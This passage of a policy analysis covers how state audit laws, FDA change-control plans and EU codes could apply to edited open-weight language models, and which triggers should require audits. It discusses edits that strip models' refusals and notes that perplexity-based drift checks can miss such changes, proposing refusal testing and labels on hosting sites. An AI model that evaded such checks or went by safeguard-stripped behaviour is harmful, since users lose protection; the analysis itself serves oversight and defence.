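From 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. Penalties under the Illinois law are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

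The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and reports, and assesses its internal controls. The law doesn't require the auditor to compare tensors or run the model. Such tests could still become part of the audit through the company's framework, because the company must comply with what it publishes. If the company promised in its framework that every edited model would have a perplexity ratio below 1.01, the auditor would have a reason to check the results.

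If someone modifies a frontier model's weights without authorisation and this leads to death or injury, a separate rule requires the developer to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened.

#### California's rules for auditors

From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must be registered. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. No state law requires anyone to test the model file, so the supplier's audit of it appears to fall outside the definition.

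The supplier's auditor could still follow some of the requirements for registered auditors. A registered auditor must meet rules on independence, explain the basis for any claim that its protocols are accurate, keep its evidence for ten years, and list anything within the audit's scope that it did not assess. It must also follow widely recognised industry standards, "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but there is no established standard for edited model files.

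A companion law, SB 813, sets up a voluntary system of independent organisations that assess AI models. Senator McNerney's office announced the signing and says the law takes effect on 1 January. A small developer could eventually use one of these organisations to make its audit more credible.

#### A law that could reach the supplier

An older California law on training data has no compute threshold. As CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) summarises it, anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians must publish documentation about its training data, and again after a substantial modification. The law defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, and the definition mentions retraining and fine-tuning.

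This trigger is based on behaviour, so a small company can meet it. Correcting one drug interaction is probably not a material change, while fine-tuning on thousands of pharmacy conversations probably is. But the law requires only information about the data, so a developer could comply fully without running the edited model.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

US medical-device law offers a precedent for the release gate. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a device with a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, it can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan.

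The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled device software, finalised in December 2024, describes three parts:

1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining a scan-reading program on images from a new type of scanner.
2. **Modification protocol.** It explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and deliver the update. The protocol includes pass marks, and a version that misses them can't go out under the plan.
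3. **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The supplier could write a similar plan for its next corrections. The plan might allow rank-one changes to one named matrix, each correcting a single drug interaction. Each corrected file would have to pass 600 new questions about the interaction, stay below a perplexity ratio of 1.01 and add no dangerous answers elsewhere. The supplier would still run every test for each correction, but it would not have to renegotiate the tests.

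The 2022 law also contains a safeguard against gradual drift. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The comparison must be with the version that the FDA cleared or approved, not a later version changed under a plan. An auditor applies the same principle by comparing every release with the original baseline model.

Other parts of the scheme suit language models less well. A tumour-detection program has a narrow task, so its manufacturer can measure how many tumours it misses in a set of labelled scans. A language model accepts any question, so its plan also needs tests of behaviour that the edit was not meant to change, and these can never be as complete.

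The FDA can also reject a plan whose pass marks are too lenient. No regulator reviews such plans for general open-weight models, so the supplier and the auditor would be approving their own plans. Anyone who downloads open weights can also make changes that no plan covers, whereas a device manufacturer usually controls its updates.

### No legal limit on perplexity

None of these laws and guidelines sets a numerical limit on how far an edited model may drift, whether measured by perplexity, KL divergence or anything else. The FDA lets manufacturers propose their own measures, and the AI Act leaves the choice to providers of high-risk systems. The best-known general standards don't set a limit either. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST is a voluntary guide with no pass thresholds. A more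 specialised technical standard might contain a drift limit, but it would be hard to call that limit established.

The closest rule to a drift bound is probably in the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. It allows a developer to treat a model as similarly safe to one it has already assessed if several conditions hold. One is that the new model scores no higher than the assessed one on light-weight benchmarks of relevant capabilities, within a negligible margin of error. This condition compares a model with a fixed reference, but it is meant to detect new dangerous abilities, so a model that had lost half of its drug warnings could easily meet it.

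No law limits perplexity drift, so a supplier that advertises a limit of 1.01 should present it as its own promise. Calling the file "compliant" because it meets that limit would mislead customers.

### Compute, behaviour or place of use

Legislators who want audits of edited models have to decide which edits should require one. The laws above use three kinds of trigger, and each would affect small publishers of open models differently.

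A compute trigger is easy to apply because an editor can check with one multiplication, before starting work, whether an edit would reach it. A volunteer can do this without hiring a lawyer. But the trigger leaves out almost every edit discussed here, including those that remove safeguards. It can also cover harmless work. Continuing to train the supplier's baseline on 5 trillion tokens of Portuguese text would reach the EU threshold even if it only improved the model's Portuguese. The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

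A trigger based on changed behaviour is closer to the harm, but a publisher may have to test its model to learn whether the law requires testing. Legislators would also have to choose a measure and a limit. A perplexity-ratio limit of 1.01 would miss the change in refusals that Kaya's experiment found at a smaller ratio. Counting any changed answer would be too strict, because it would cover practically every compressed copy on Hugging Face.

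The cost depends mainly on whether a person has to read the answers. A pharmacist who spends one minute on each of 3,000 answers needs 50 hours. A company that sells software to pharmacies can afford that, but most volunteers would stop publishing. An automated refusal test is much cheaper. At the price Schnabl and colleagues give for an ordinary GPU, generating 300-token answers to 2,000 prompts costs about 72 cents, plus the fee for a language model to judge them.

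A trigger based on place of use puts the duty to audit on whoever uses the model in a pharmacy, a hospital or another high-stakes setting. The AI Act's high-risk rules and the FDA's device rules both work roughly this way. Volunteers can publish freely, and the company that has to run the tests knows its users and earns money from them. But that company may not know which baseline the publisher used or what the edit changed, and fifty companies that use the same file might each pay for the same audit. This trigger also doesn't cover someone who downloads a model without safeguards and runs it at home.

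For mistakes like the one the supplier corrected, place of use is probably the best trigger, because a wrong answer about simvastatin is much more dangerous in a pharmacy than in a tool for writing fiction. This trigger would work better if every publisher also had to name the baseline, list the changed tensors and publish the file hashes, most of which a script can do in minutes.

Edits that remove refusals need a different rule, since the people most likely to misuse them won't be running a regulated business. The most practical option is for sites such as Hugging Face to run the refusal test, which takes little compute, on uploaded models and label the results. Publishers could avoid the label by hosting their files elsewhere, but labeling would still mean that fewer people download such a model without knowing that its refusals had been removed.
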